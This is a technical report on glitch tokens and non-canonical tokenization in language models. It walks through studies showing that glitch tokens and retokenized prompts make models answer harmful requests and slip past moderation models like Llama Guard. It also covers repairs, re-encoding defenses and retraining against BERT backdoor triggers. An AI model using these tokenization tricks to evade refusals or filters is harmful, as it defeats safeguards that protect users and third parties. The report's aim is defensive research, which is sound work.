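GPT-5's weights are secret, but OpenAI has released open-weight models, called GPT-OSS, that use the same tokenizer. In *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025), Lennart Finke looked for unusual rows in the GPT-OSS embeddings and then tried the corresponding tokens on GPT-5. When he asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a word in Malayalam, an unrelated language, that apparently means "people".

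Finke also selected the 50 Chinese tokens with the largest embedding norms, many of them phrases from lottery and adult websites. He asked several models to translate each one four times. GPT-5 translated some correctly all four times and never got others right. Claude 4, which served as a control, was always correct, so the phrases weren't too hard to translate.

These results make the norm harder to use as an indicator, because completely unused tokens should have small norms. Finke concludes that the tokens GPT-5 recognized had appeared in its training at least once, though probably not often. A commenter on the article warned that many factors affect the norm and that it can't settle the question without further experiments. The evidence that GPT-5 mishandled certain tokens doesn't depend on Finke's explanation.

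For GPT-6, the source is a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum titled "ChatGPT 6 (High) infinite token repetition loop". The title describes a model that won't stop repeating itself, which is weak evidence that GPT-6 has glitch tokens because such loops can happen without them. Sebastian Raschka's guide to these loops lists several ordinary causes, including errors in the text-generation code and a tokenizer that doesn't match the model. In *"are" you chewing my tokens?* (2026), a bug report on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 produced about a thousand tokens of the word "are", which is certainly not under-trained. Cursor's staff replied that they had seen such loops in other models too.

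*Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), a forum post, describes how Claude Opus 5 responds to a short message that refers to text "below" and then ends. The model often invented long passages, as if it were still writing the user's message, instead of pointing out that the text was missing. The message contains only common words and a dash, and the post doesn't mention any rare token. Its author thinks the model was completing what looked like an unfinished prompt. Some readers couldn't reproduce the effect, while one saw it about 70% of the time after adjusting the message.

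The post wasn't the first report. *What Claude Saw Below* mentions an earlier Reddit thread, and *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*, from the blog Austin's Nerdy Things (2026), credits posts on X from July 27, 2026. Those posts appeared three days after the date on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model.

The blogger measured the behavior in more than 1,300 calls to the model. A message with only three dashes, which markdown (a simple formatting language) treats as a dividing line, often produced a long invented document. Two dashes, which have no such meaning in markdown, got a normal reply, as did the HTML tag for a dividing line. On Anthropic's own service, the three dashes produced a document in 7 to 10 of 12 calls without a system message, and in none of 24 calls when a system message explained that the model was chatting with a user.

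An under-trained token is an unlikely cause, since dashes and headings are common in training data and a sentence of context wouldn't fix an untrained embedding. The model seems to have been confused about whether the user had finished writing, which is closer to the role confusion discussed in the previous section. Opus 5 may have glitch tokens, but these reports aren't evidence of any.

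## Glitch tokens and refusals, and what repair or removal changes

A glitch token can make a model misread a product name. Researchers have also suspected for years that it can make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. In a 2026 test, three models gave unsafe answers to nearly a quarter of harmful requests that contained glitch tokens, and repairing the tokens prevented most of those answers. But the test didn't include the same requests without glitch tokens, so it doesn't show how many of the unsafe answers the tokens caused.

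### The hypothesis and the early evidence

Safety training uses example requests made up mostly of well-trained tokens. If a harmful request contains a token with a barely trained embedding, the model's internal calculations may differ from any those examples produced, and the tendency to refuse might not carry over. Land and Bartolo raise this possibility, writing that under-trained tokens could help people get around guardrails "by pushing the model beyond its trained distribution", but their experiments included no harmful requests.

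There is good evidence that glitch tokens disturb a model's calculations. In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared how Llama 2 processed 6,425 glitch tokens and the same number of normal ones. The two groups differed in their attention patterns and in the activations, or output values, of neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. These differences were strongest in the layers closer to the output. The paper also warns that glitch tokens can lead to harmful text, but this comparison used only requests to repeat a token.

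*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the detector GlitchHunter and found 7,895 glitch tokens in seven models. It lists the potential to produce toxic content among its main findings, but the evidence is one example, in which a string of punctuation led an older OpenAI model to insult the user. The paper gives no rate, and the example doesn't show a failure to refuse, because the user hadn't asked for anything harmful.

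In another example from Li and colleagues, GPT-4 refused to repeat an offensive word. They counted this as a symptom of a glitch token, but the model was probably following its safety training.

A model can fail to refuse a harmful prompt without giving a harmful answer. vauban's *Tokenizer Embedding Analysis*, the documentation for a testing tool, reports that two small Qwen models usually responded to harmful prompts containing glitch tokens with a meaningless mixture of languages.

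### Harmful requests that contain glitch tokens

In August 2026, Tang, Qi and colleagues reported in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* that glitch tokens readily bypass safety mechanisms. They found that the effect transfers between model families and tokenizers and extends to commercial models and moderation systems, which screen text for harmful content. Their study was one of two from 2026 that measured unsafe output directly. The average rate of unsafe output fell from 96.36% to 2.87% after they repaired the tokens with a method called GlitchEdit. They informed nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

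Several of the same researchers followed the August protocol in October's GlitchPatch paper. For each of three models, Tang and colleagues wrote 1,000 harmful prompts and put in each one a glitch token chosen at random from all those they had found in that model. GPT-5.6-Terra then judged whether each reply was unsafe. On a sample of 100 replies, its verdicts matched those of two human annotators 93% of the time.

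Mistral-7B gave unsafe replies to 30.9% of the prompts, Qwen3.8-27B to 22.1% and Llama-3.1-70B to 17.3%. The average, 23.4%, is about a quarter of the rate in the August study. The random choice of tokens may explain part of the gap. Between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens in these three models failed only the length test, so the models may have learned them well. Including them could make the average much lower than the rate for the most disruptive tokens.

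The replies were also limited to 64 tokens, so the judge often saw only the beginning of an answer. This is enough to show that a model has started to comply, but it doesn't always show whether the model would have given useful details. The paper also doesn't divide the remaining replies into refusals, harmless answers and nonsense.

The larger problem is that Tang and colleagues report no control results for the same requests with an ordinary token instead of the glitch token, or with no added token. Safety-trained models answer some harmful requests even without a glitch token. If Mistral had given unsafe replies to 25% of the plain requests, the glitch tokens would have added about 6 percentage points, compared with about 26 if it had done so for only 5%.

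In *Tokenization Attacks on LLMs*, a post from HiddenLayer, security researcher Yeung (2026) writes that glitch tokens now often have little effect because modern training reduces many of the problems, but he gives no measurements. The result for Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, would be evidence against this view if glitch tokens caused most of its unsafe replies, but without a control, nobody can tell whether they did.

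### Four ways to repair a glitch token

The GlitchPatch paper compares four repairs, which act at different points between the tokenizer and the model's output. GlitchProber, from Zhang and colleagues, adjusts activations while the model runs. It first identifies neurons that are active for more than 99% of normal tokens and neurons that stay quiet for all of them. When a known glitch token appears, the software changes the activation *a*ᵢ of each of these neurons:

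*a*ᵢ ← *a*ᵢ + β, if the neuron should be active

*a*ᵢ ← *a*ᵢ / α, if the neuron should be quiet

The values of β and α depend on the average difference between glitch tokens and normal ones. Zhang and colleagues adjusted only layers 19 to 28 of Llama 2's 32 layers, because changes very close to the output made the repair less effective.

GlitchEdit, from the August study, blends the glitch token's row in the embedding matrix with the rows of one to ten nearby normal tokens. It tries different proportions and keeps a blend only if it passes a behavioral test. This needs no training and doesn't slow the model down, but in a model with tied embeddings, it also changes how readily the model produces the token.

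Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, add a small adapter to the later feed-forward layers. If *W* is one of the original weight matrices, the model uses

*W*′ = *W* + λ*AB*

where *A* and *B* are small matrices that the researchers train. The switch λ is 1 when the prompt contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise, so other prompts go through the original model. The training data consists of questions about glitch tokens, such as requests to repeat them, with the correct answers. The adapter adds less than 0.1% to the number of parameters.

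GlitchPatch leaves the model unchanged and replaces the glitch token's ID with the IDs of normal tokens that spell the same text. It finds the replacement in advance by searching the whole vocabulary for possible spellings, ranking them with a quick estimate and testing up to eight on the model. Each spelling gets a score based on twelve test prompts:

*U* = *f*/12 − 2*b*/*m* − 0.02*k*/8

Here *m* is the number of prompts the model passed with the original token, *f* is the number of failures the replacement fixes, *b* is the number of new failures, and *k* is the number of extra tokens. Suppose the model originally passed six prompts and failed six. A three-token spelling that fixes five failures but causes a new one scores 5/12 − 2/6 − 0.04/8, or about 0.08, just above the required 0.05. The spelling must also pass three basic checks and four final test prompts before the software stores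 it as a rule.

Tang and colleagues count a token as fixed if the repaired model passes all three of their tests on it. On ten models, GlitchPatch fixed 85.10% of glitch tokens on average, compared with 70.73% for GlitchCleaner, 58.39% for GlitchEdit and 24.63% for GlitchProber. Fan and colleagues had reported 86.88% for their own method, and Zhang and colleagues 50.06% for theirs, but on different models and with different criteria.

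Replacing a token with GlitchPatch also lowered the model's prediction loss on the next 32 tokens by 3.8% on average, although those tokens were the same in both versions. This supports the idea that a glitch token also disturbs how the model processes nearby text. Ordinary performance barely changed. The replacement rules applied to 489 benchmark questions across the ten models, and five answers became correct while two became incorrect.

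Each set of GlitchPatch rules works for only one tokenizer and one version of a model, so a developer must repeat the search after fine-tuning. The search takes up to about two hours on eight A100 processors. Some tokens have no alternative spelling, including 5% of those in Qwen3.8-27B. The rules change only the input, so they don't prevent a model from producing a glitch token in its reply.

### What the repairs did to unsafe output

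The next table shows the average results for the three models in the safety test. The "fixed" column is the average of the paper's separate figures for these models.

| Repair | Where it acts | Glitch tokens fixed | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 23.4% |
| GlitchProber | Activations | 26.3% | 21.2% |
| GlitchEdit | Embedding rows | 59.5% | 8.8% |
| GlitchCleaner | Added adapter | 73.3% | 15.6% |
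| GlitchPatch | Input token IDs | 86.7% | 6.1% |

GlitchPatch's result is good evidence that how a prompt represents one string can affect whether the model answers safely. The repair changed only the token IDs for that string and left the text and the weights the same. This comparison doesn't need a control with ordinary tokens.

The reason for the improvement is less certain. The repair replaces a token the model understands poorly, but it also splits a string into pieces, and splitting might make a model more cautious even when the original token is normal. Splitting is less likely to be the whole explanation, because GlitchEdit splits nothing and still reduced unsafe replies by more than half. However, Tang and colleagues describe GlitchEdit as targeting unsafe behavior directly, so its result may not depend only on helping the model understand the token.

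A model's understanding of a token and its refusal of harmful requests evidently don't always improve together. GlitchCleaner fixed more tokens than GlitchEdit but left nearly twice as many unsafe replies. One possible reason, which nobody seems to have tested, is that GlitchCleaner's adapter was trained on questions the model should answer and is then active for the whole prompt, including the harmful part. A developer who repairs glitch tokens for safety reasons should test refusals separately.

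The repaired rate of 6.1% can't substitute for the missing control, partly because GlitchPatch didn't replace every token. It had rules for 89.2% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens, and prompts with the other 10.8% reached the model unchanged. If those prompts produced unsafe replies at the original rate of 22.1%, they would account for 2.4 percentage points of that model's repaired rate of 4.9%, or about half. The rate for prompts with a replaced token would then be about 2.8%.

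The requests behind this lower figure still contain an odd string, which may affect the answer however the tokenizer splits it. If plain requests also produced unsafe replies about 3% of the time, the repair would have restored the model's usual behavior. If they did so 10% of the time, the repaired prompts would be safer than ordinary ones, and the splitting or the odd string would be a more likely cause of the lower rate. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by running the same requests with no added token, with an ordinary token, and with that ordinary token split into pieces.

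### Deleting merge rules

A simpler approach is to stop the tokenizer from producing glitch tokens by deleting the merge rule that creates each one, so that the text stays in smaller pieces. Tang and colleagues tried this on two models before they developed GlitchPatch. They deleted the rules for all known glitch tokens, kept the vocabulary and the other rules, and retested every vocabulary entry. The percentages in the table come from the paper, and the approximate counts are calculated from them.

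| Model | Glitch tokens before | Fixed | Normal tokens broken | Glitch tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22,026 (17.17%) | 36.82% (about 8,110) | 9.73% (about 10,340) | about 24,250 (18.91%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29,451 (11.86%) | 40.73% (about 12,000) | 6.48% (about 14,180) | about 31,640 (12.74%) |

The deletions fixed more than a third of the glitch tokens, but each model ended up with more glitch tokens than before because byte-pair encoding builds long tokens from shorter ones. In Qwen3.8-27B, the tokenizer builds the normal token "Infrastructure" from the glitch token "rastructure". Without the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer can no longer form "Infrastructure" and encodes the word as three tokens. The model then fails at least one of the tests on a word it previously handled correctly.

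The toy vocabulary from the start of the report has the same weakness. Deleting the merge rule that creates its untrained "es" token would also make "est" and "est·" impossible to form, and "lowest" would grow from two tokens to five. Fragments like "es" are under-trained because later merges absorb them into longer tokens, so deleting their rules risks breaking those longer tokens.

Tang and colleagues also deleted the rules that build the glitch tokens' parts, and then the rules one level below those. Each further deletion did more damage to normal tokens, but the share of glitch tokens fixed did not rise consistently. It went from 36.82% to 33.14% and then 37.84% on Llama, and from 40.73% to 44.23% and then 38.61% on Qwen.

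They then applied the simplest split only where a glitch token appeared in the final input. This avoided the damage to words such as "Infrastructure", but it fixed only 38.38% of glitch tokens on Llama and 41.86% on Qwen. GlitchPatch fixed 85.00% and 87.50% on the same models by choosing a separate spelling for each token. Most of its advantage in fixing tokens therefore comes from that choice, because the spelling that follows the merge rules is often poor.

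The deletion experiment measured repetition, spelling and length, so it doesn't show what happens to refusals. If unfamiliar tokens weaken refusals, deleting merge rules could strengthen them on some prompts and weaken them on others. The harm might affect more users than the benefit, because words like "Infrastructure" are probably more common in ordinary text than isolated glitch tokens.

### Pruning the vocabulary

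Pruning removes a token's vocabulary entry and its embedding rows, which also makes the model smaller. Like deleting a merge rule, pruning can make longer tokens unreachable. This happens when the tokenizer needs the pruned entry to build them and the developer doesn't change the merge rules.

A smaller vocabulary doesn't necessarily contain fewer glitch tokens. Li and colleagues compared two generations of the Chinese model ChatGLM, whose vocabulary shrank from 130,344 entries to 64,794. Their detector found about 551 glitch tokens in the older model and 3,677 in the newer one. The detector missed a larger share of glitch tokens in the older model, but correcting for this still gives an increase from roughly 1,200 to 5,300. The two models have different tokenizers and weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pruning, and the smaller vocabulary may not be the cause.

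These counts don't measure refusals either, but the softmax formula shows how pruning changes the model's choice of its next token. If entry *j* had probability *p*ⱼ and the other scores stay the same, removing it raises the probability of every other entry *i* to

*p*ᵢ′ = *p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ⱼ)

An under-trained token usually has a probability near zero, so removing it would barely change the reply. Removing a token that often begins a refusal could matter much more, because the model would have to express the refusal another way. A developer who removes tokens from a safety-trained model therefore needs to test its refusals again, even if its scores on ordinary benchmarks haven't changed.

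## Retokenization: the same text split into other tokens

GlitchPatch makes some prompts safer by replacing a glitch token with other tokens that spell the same string. Retokenization can make this kind of change to a whole text, but it can also make prompts less safe. In experiments from 2025, three models gave more compliant answers to harmful requests when the same wording was split into different tokens.

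### Counting and comparing tokenizations

A tokenization of a text σ is any sequence of vocabulary entries that decodes to σ. With the decoder κ defined earlier, the set of all of them is

*T*(σ) = {δ : κ(δ) = σ}

The canonical tokenization τ(σ) is one member of this set.

One can count the members by reading the text from left to right. Let *N*(*j*) be the number of ways to build the first *j* symbols, with *N*(0) = 1. Each token *t* that ends at position *j* contributes the number of ways to build what comes before it:

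*N*(*j*) = Σₜ *N*(*j* − |*t*|)

The table applies this to "lowest" in the toy vocabulary of sixteen entries, where the word has seven symbols, including the end-of-word mark.

| Symbol | l | o | w | e | s | t | · |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that end here | l | o, lo | w, low | e | s, es | t, est | ·, est· |
| Ways to build the text so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

Combining the three ways to spell "low" with the four ways to spell "est·" gives the same twelve tokenizations as before. A text of ten such words would have 12¹⁰ tokenizations, or about 62 billion, so researchers can test only a sample of them.

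*Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) measures a tokenization's distance from the canonical one as the number of tokens one must insert to turn the canonical sequence into it. Deletions don't count. The appendix gives a shortcut that counts new token boundaries instead, but the two counts differ.

| Tokenization of "lowest" | Tokens inserted | New boundaries |
|---|---|---|
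| low, est· (canonical) | 0 | 0 |
| lo, w, est· | 2 | 1 |
| low, es, t, · | 3 | 2 |
| l, o, w, e, s, t, · | 7 | 5 |

In their experiments, Geh and colleagues appear to measure distance by the number of insertions. This measure isn't symmetric, since splitting "low" into "lo" and "w" takes two insertions and joining them again takes one. To compare texts of different lengths, they divide each distance by the largest possible one, giving a value between 0 and 1.

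### How well models read other tokenizations

Geh and colleagues first tested whether models can still answer a question correctly when it is split into different tokens. They wrote 15 multiple-choice questions, such as one asking for the capital of France, and sampled 128 tokenizations of each question at every distance from the canonical one. They tested Llama 3 (1 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion). Accuracy fell gradually as the distance grew. The test was very small, but a much larger one gave a similar result.

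Zheng and colleagues ran three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, reading and math. They either split the prompt's tokens at random into smaller valid ones or gave every character its own token. The table shows how much of its usual score each model kept on average.

| Model | Random splitting | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
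| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The averages don't show the large differences between tasks. On a set of hard science questions, random splitting lowered Qwen's accuracy only from 86.4% to 84.6%, but OLMo's from 77.0% to 39.6%.

A different tokenization can also improve a model's accuracy. Llama's tokenizer groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do with commas, the model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

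Models that had only been pretrained, by contrast, wrote garbled text full of misspellings when given a prompt with one token per character, although the text sometimes showed that they had understood the request. Zheng and colleagues separated understanding from fluency with two further tests on Llama-3.1-8B. The pretrained version correctly repeated a non-canonically tokenized word 90.8% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%. But when given a misspelled word and a correctly spelled word in non-canonical tokens, both versions did little better than guessing at which was misspelled.

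Both versions therefore seem to treat unusual tokens as typing errors. The pretrained model continues the text in the same style, including the errors. Instruction tuning teaches the model to write a clean reply whatever the user's message looks like. In a smaller experiment, this ability nearly disappeared when Zheng and colleagues removed the chat template that separates the message from the reply.

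Retokenization may do less harm in English than in other languages. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested three models on six tasks in 27 languages. Random tokenization lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 23.8% on average, compared with 11.4% for Qwen3-8B and 9.9% for Gemma-3-12B. Languages that the tokenizer already splits into many pieces tended to suffer more. The loss mostly remained when the new sequence was about as long as the canonical one, so extra length isn't the main cause.

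### The effect on refusals

Geh and colleagues then changed the tokenization of harmful requests from three published collections without changing the wording. They compared the canonical tokenization of each request with a non-canonical one they had selected to make the model comply. For each request they generated 32 replies and scored them with StrongREJECT, an automatic grader that scores refusals and useless answers near 0 and relevant, detailed answers near 1. The table shows the mean score before and after the change.

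| Collection | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.023, 0.275 | 0.020, 0.150 | 0.015, 0.214 |
| Malicious | 0.176, 0.517 | 0.042, 0.104 | 0.036, 0.238 |
| Masterkey | 0.272, 0.451 | 0.219, 0.290 | 0.231, 0.370 |

The score rose in all nine cases. A score of 0.275 could come from a few complete answers or many partial ones, so it isn't the share of requests that a model answered. Still, the rise on AdvBench is large compared with the starting values, and the text of the requests can't have caused it.

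Llama 3 was the most affected. On the other two models, some attacks that change the text of the prompt scored higher than retokenization. For example, on AdvBench with Gemma 2, an attack that adds text before and after the request scored 0.429, compared with 0.150 for retokenization.

Even randomly chosen tokenizations may have some effect. When Geh and colleagues randomly sampled tokenizations of a single harmful request, the canonical version tended to score lowest. One request is weak evidence, but an earlier study of random splitting, described below, also found signs that it weakens refusals.

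The altered requests also got past moderation models more often. On AdvBench, Llama Guard failed to flag 3.3% of the requests in their normal form and 16.2% of the altered ones. ShieldGemma already missed 53.3% in their normal form, and this rose to 63.3% for the altered ones. In this test, the moderation models received the altered token IDs. A moderation model that receives decoded text would tokenize it in the usual way, so the change would have no effect.

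### Why refusals might not carry over

Geh and colleagues use the difference between pretraining and safety training to explain why a model can understand a request well enough to answer it but not well enough to refuse it.

They start from the claim that pretraining teaches a model to link a text's meaning to many tokenizations, even though each training text arrives in only one. This claim has good support. Related words often have unrelated tokens (GPT-2 has one token for "dictionary" but splits "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries"), so a model benefits from learning how its tokens are spelled. The pretrained Llama's 90.8% on repeating words also supports the claim.

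They add that safety training comes later, uses far less data and presents it in canonical form, which is a fair description of common practice. They infer that the tendency to refuse, unlike the model's grasp of the text's meaning, doesn't carry over to other tokenizations. A model can then understand a non-canonical request but not refuse it. If they are right, developers might have to build safety into pretraining.

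The weakest part of this explanation is the inference that behavior learned from less data carries over less to other tokenizations. Zheng and colleagues found that models learn to reply fluently to non-canonical prompts during instruction tuning. Like safety training, instruction tuning comes after pretraining, uses comparatively little data and presents it in its canonical tokenization. The amount of data therefore can't be the whole reason that refusals carry over less well. Perhaps refusing depends more on recognizing particular words, or perhaps a prompt that seems full of typing errors is less similar to the harmful requests in the training examples. Nobody appears to have tested either idea.

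In the closest test of the explanation, *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026), the team fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters to answer questions about the letters in words. The version trained on canonical tokenizations answered 94.0% of the test questions correctly, but its accuracy fell by 29.8 points when the questions were tokenized randomly. Training on sufficiently varied tokenizations almost eliminated this drop and left accuracy on canonically tokenized questions about the same. When the team chose tokenizations to cause wrong answers, the canonically trained version's accuracy fell to 6.1%, while that of a version trained on varied tokenizations fell only to 69.6%.

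Fine-tuning on a single tokenization can therefore leave a new skill fragile, which must be true for the explanation to hold. But questions about letters depend on spelling more than most tasks do, so the result may not apply to refusals.

Ghosh and Jyothi got a less encouraging result. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English science questions, using up to thirty tokenizations of each, and tested it in all 27 languages. Accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.8% on random tokenizations and from 78.3% to 81.8% on canonical ones, so the relative loss from random tokenization barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.6%. They call the method an effective mitigation, but it mostly improved the model's general accuracy. Varying the tokenizations did help slightly, because training on thirty identical canonical copies increased the relative loss to 9.4%.

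Neither team measured refusals, and evidence on refusals in models from 2025 and 2026 is scarce. In Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model and one of the models in the GlitchPatch test, a non-canonical tokenization of one string made unsafe replies less common. That test changed only glitch tokens, which the model already handled badly, so it doesn't contradict the 2025 results, but it does mean that non-canonical input isn't always less safe.

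### Who can choose the token IDs

An attacker can use retokenization only by controlling the token IDs that the model receives. Most people send text to a chat service, which encodes it with its own tokenizer and produces the canonical tokenization. For the same reason, a web page or email can't carry a chosen tokenization into an agent's prompt, although it can carry the name of a control token.

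Systems that accept token IDs directly are exposed to retokenization attacks, including some programming interfaces and any open-weight model that people run themselves. Geh and colleagues note that their selection method also needs the model's output probabilities, which many companies don't reveal. They suggest that a service could accept only text, but warn that this would inconvenience customers who need access to tokens for fine-tuning or computing embeddings.

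Retokenization adds little for someone who runs an open-weight model privately, because they could also fine-tune the model to stop refusing. The finding matters more to a company that offers a model to the public, relies on the model's refusals and lets customers submit token IDs.

### Decoding and encoding again

Such a company can decode each prompt and encode it again before passing it to the model. If a customer submits the sequence δ, the model receives τ(κ(δ)), the canonical tokenization of the same text. The result is the same however the customer split the text into tokens.

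Geh and colleagues write that this solves the problem completely only if token IDs and strings correspond one to one, which they rarely do. In Gemma 2, for example, the IDs 330 and 235317 both decode to "q". The researchers count 8,381 pairs of IDs that share a string in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3.

These totals overstate the problem, because *n* IDs that decode to the same string form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a few hundred IDs produce a great many pairs. The shared string is most likely the replacement symbol, which software prints when it can't read a character. UTF-8 stores every character outside basic English text as two to four bytes, and a token that holds only some of a character's bytes decodes to this symbol when decoded alone.

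| Tokenizer | Pairs counted | IDs sharing one string that would explain nearly all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 8,381 | 128 (8,128 pairs) |
| OLMo 2 | 121,995 | 494 (121,771 pairs) |
| Llama 3 | 309,862 | 787 (309,291 pairs) |

Land and Bartolo found that Gemma's tokenizers have an entry for each of the 256 byte values. Exactly 128 of those values can't stand for a character by themselves, and they would account for 97% of the pairs for Gemma 2. The figures for OLMo 2 and Llama 3 are more speculative. Both vocabularies probably contain several hundred character fragments, including longer ones left over from merges, but these may not all decode to the same string. The estimates come from the totals alone, because Geh and colleagues don't break their counts down.

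Fragments rarely cause trouble for the defense. Software normally joins all the bytes in a sequence before interpreting them, so an emoji split across several tokens decodes correctly. Information is lost only if the bytes don't form complete characters, as when a prompt stops in the middle of one. This can happen with text a model wrote, since byte-level tokenizers unavoidably allow models to generate ill-formed text, according to *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025). The model then receives a replacement symbol in place of the fragment, which changes the text slightly, but the tokenization is still canonical.

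True duplicates such as "q" don't weaken the defense either, because the encoder returns the same ID whichever one the customer sends. ID 330 is probably one of the redundant byte entries mentioned earlier. The step discards the customer's choice of ID, as intended. The objection is sound for anyone who needs to recover the original IDs exactly, but it is a much weaker argument about safety.

Control tokens are a more practical concern. An attacker can write a control token's name in a prompt, where it is split into ordinary tokens. If a service decodes the prompt and encodes it again with the default settings, the name becomes a real control token. The service can avoid this by encoding each message separately with nameless tokenization.

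Encoding a prompt again would also undo GlitchPatch's repairs unless the software applied them afterward, and it would remove the benefit of grouping digits from the right. A service can instead apply the round-trip test and reject any prompt whose IDs change. The same test works on a model's replies. *FragToken* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a supplier could train a model to write ordinary answers in about twice as many tokens as necessary, which makes the model more expensive to run without making the visible text much longer.

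### Splitting tokens at random as a defense

Researchers proposed retokenization as a defense before they studied it as an attack. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested it against adversarial suffixes, strings of odd text that a computer optimizes to make a model comply with the request before them. A suffix may depend on an exact sequence of tokens, so splitting those tokens might break it. The defense uses BPE-dropout, which skips a random share of the merge rules while encoding a prompt.

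The next table gives the attack success rate for harmful requests with and without a suffix. In each cell, the first figure is for normal tokenization and the second is for encoding with 40% of the merges skipped.

| Model | With adversarial suffix | Without suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79%, 52% | 6%, 11% |
| Guanaco | 95%, 52% | 31%, 33% |
| Falcon | 70%, 78% | 78%, 73% |

Random splitting helped Vicuna and Guanaco, though about half of the attacks still worked, and it didn't help Falcon. Having another model paraphrase the prompt worked much better on Vicuna, cutting the attack success rate from 79% to 5%.

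Vicuna answered nearly twice as many harmful requests without a suffix when their tokens were split, an early sign of the problem that Geh and colleagues later measured. The 2023 researchers concluded that models are bad at refusing when the normal tokenization is disrupted, and they suggested correcting this by using random splitting during fine-tuning. But in their own results, Guanaco's rate barely changed at this setting and Falcon's fell.

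The defense also made ordinary answers worse. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, Vicuna's win rate fell from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%. Split prompts also contain more tokens, so they take up more of a model's context window. Researchers still use the method for comparison. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025), for example, includes a version that skips 20% of the merges.

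These results give a company reason to prefer canonical encoding to random splitting for plain requests. Canonical encoding restores the kind of tokenization on which the model learned to refuse, whereas random splitting moves the prompt away from it. But canonical encoding does nothing against an adversarial suffix, because the suffix works through its text, which re-encoding leaves unchanged.

### Token splitting against backdoor triggers

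Splitting can also weaken a backdoor in a model's weights. Ding, Niu and Yi (2025), in *MBTSAD*, applied it during retraining rather than to prompts. They assume the defender has downloaded a BERT text classifier with a hidden trigger word, doesn't know the word, and has a fifth of the clean training data. The defender makes three altered copies of each clean text by splitting some of its words at random places, and retrains the classifier on them. The defender then trains the original classifier to imitate the retrained one's internal calculations.

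Ding and colleagues tried this on three kinds of backdoor. The table gives the results on a set of movie reviews. The embedding row backdoor is the 2021 attack described earlier, which changes one word's vector.

| Backdoor | Attack success before | After retraining on split text | After the full method | Accuracy before and after the full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 89.9% | 33.4% | 9.7% | 91.3%, 90.2% |
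| Layer weights | 94.4% | 26.0% | 15.9% | 90.7%, 90.7% |
| Embedding row | 95.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% | 91.2%, 89.1% |

Retraining on the same clean texts without splitting them worked far less well, leaving attack success rates of 65% to 94%. Splitting therefore accounts for much of the improvement. Ding and colleagues think the split texts are so unlike the original training data that the classifier has to learn more general features, which weakens the link between the trigger and the attacker's label.

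Ding and colleagues' retokenization is looser than the kind Geh and colleagues studied because it changes the text as well as the tokens. For example, "stirring" becomes "st irring". Ding and colleagues also tested only classifiers with backdoors triggered by words, not whole sentences. A chat model that writes long replies would be a harder case.

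## Tokenizer failures without an attacker

A model can receive unusual token IDs that nobody chose if the software that converts or loads it splits text differently from the tokenizer used in training. The model will usually still write fluent replies. Since 2024, developers have documented several of these faults in widely used models. None of the reports describes a test of refusals or other safety behavior, so the effect on safety can only be inferred.

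### Llama 3 and the missing splitting pattern

llama.cpp is an open-source program that runs GGUF models on ordinary computers. Until late April 2024, its conversion script copied a model's vocabulary into the GGUF file but didn't record which pattern the pre-tokenizer uses to split text into chunks. Merge rules work only inside a chunk, so the wrong pattern can produce the wrong tokens even if the vocabulary and the rules are correct. In the toy vocabulary, for instance, a pattern that cut "lowest" after "lo" would give "lo", "w" and "est·" instead of "low" and "est·".

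Meta had released Llama 3 by April 18, 2024, when Willison noted its new vocabulary of 128,000 entries in *Andrej Karpathy's Llama 3 review* (2024). The repair, *llama : improve BPE pre-processing + LLaMA 3 and Deepseek support* (ggerganov, 2024), built on code that other contributors had written for DeepSeek's models. Reviewers were still commenting on the repair on April 28, so new conversions of Llama 3 had the fault for at least ten days.

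Files converted before the repair kept the fault for longer. llama.cpp's *llama : fix BPE pre-tokenization* added a field for the splitting pattern and a prominent warning for files without it. smcleod wrote in *Have these quants had their pre-tokenizer fixed* that many Llama 3 conversions lacked the pattern. James3 got the warning with Command R, as described in *Missing pre-tokenizer type, model should be regenerated*, so the problem went beyond Llama 3. Some users were still seeing the warning at the end of May.

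The repair also added a check, which llama.cpp's script *convert-hf-to-gguf-update.py* generates. The converter encodes one long string that mixes emoji, runs of digits, several writing systems and English contractions. It computes a hash of the resulting IDs, a short code that changes if any ID changes, and stops if it finds no match in a list of known models. The script also writes 43 test strings for each supported model, with the IDs the original tokenizer gives them. The developers disabled another string, in Vietnamese, and noted that the Llama 3 version fails on it.

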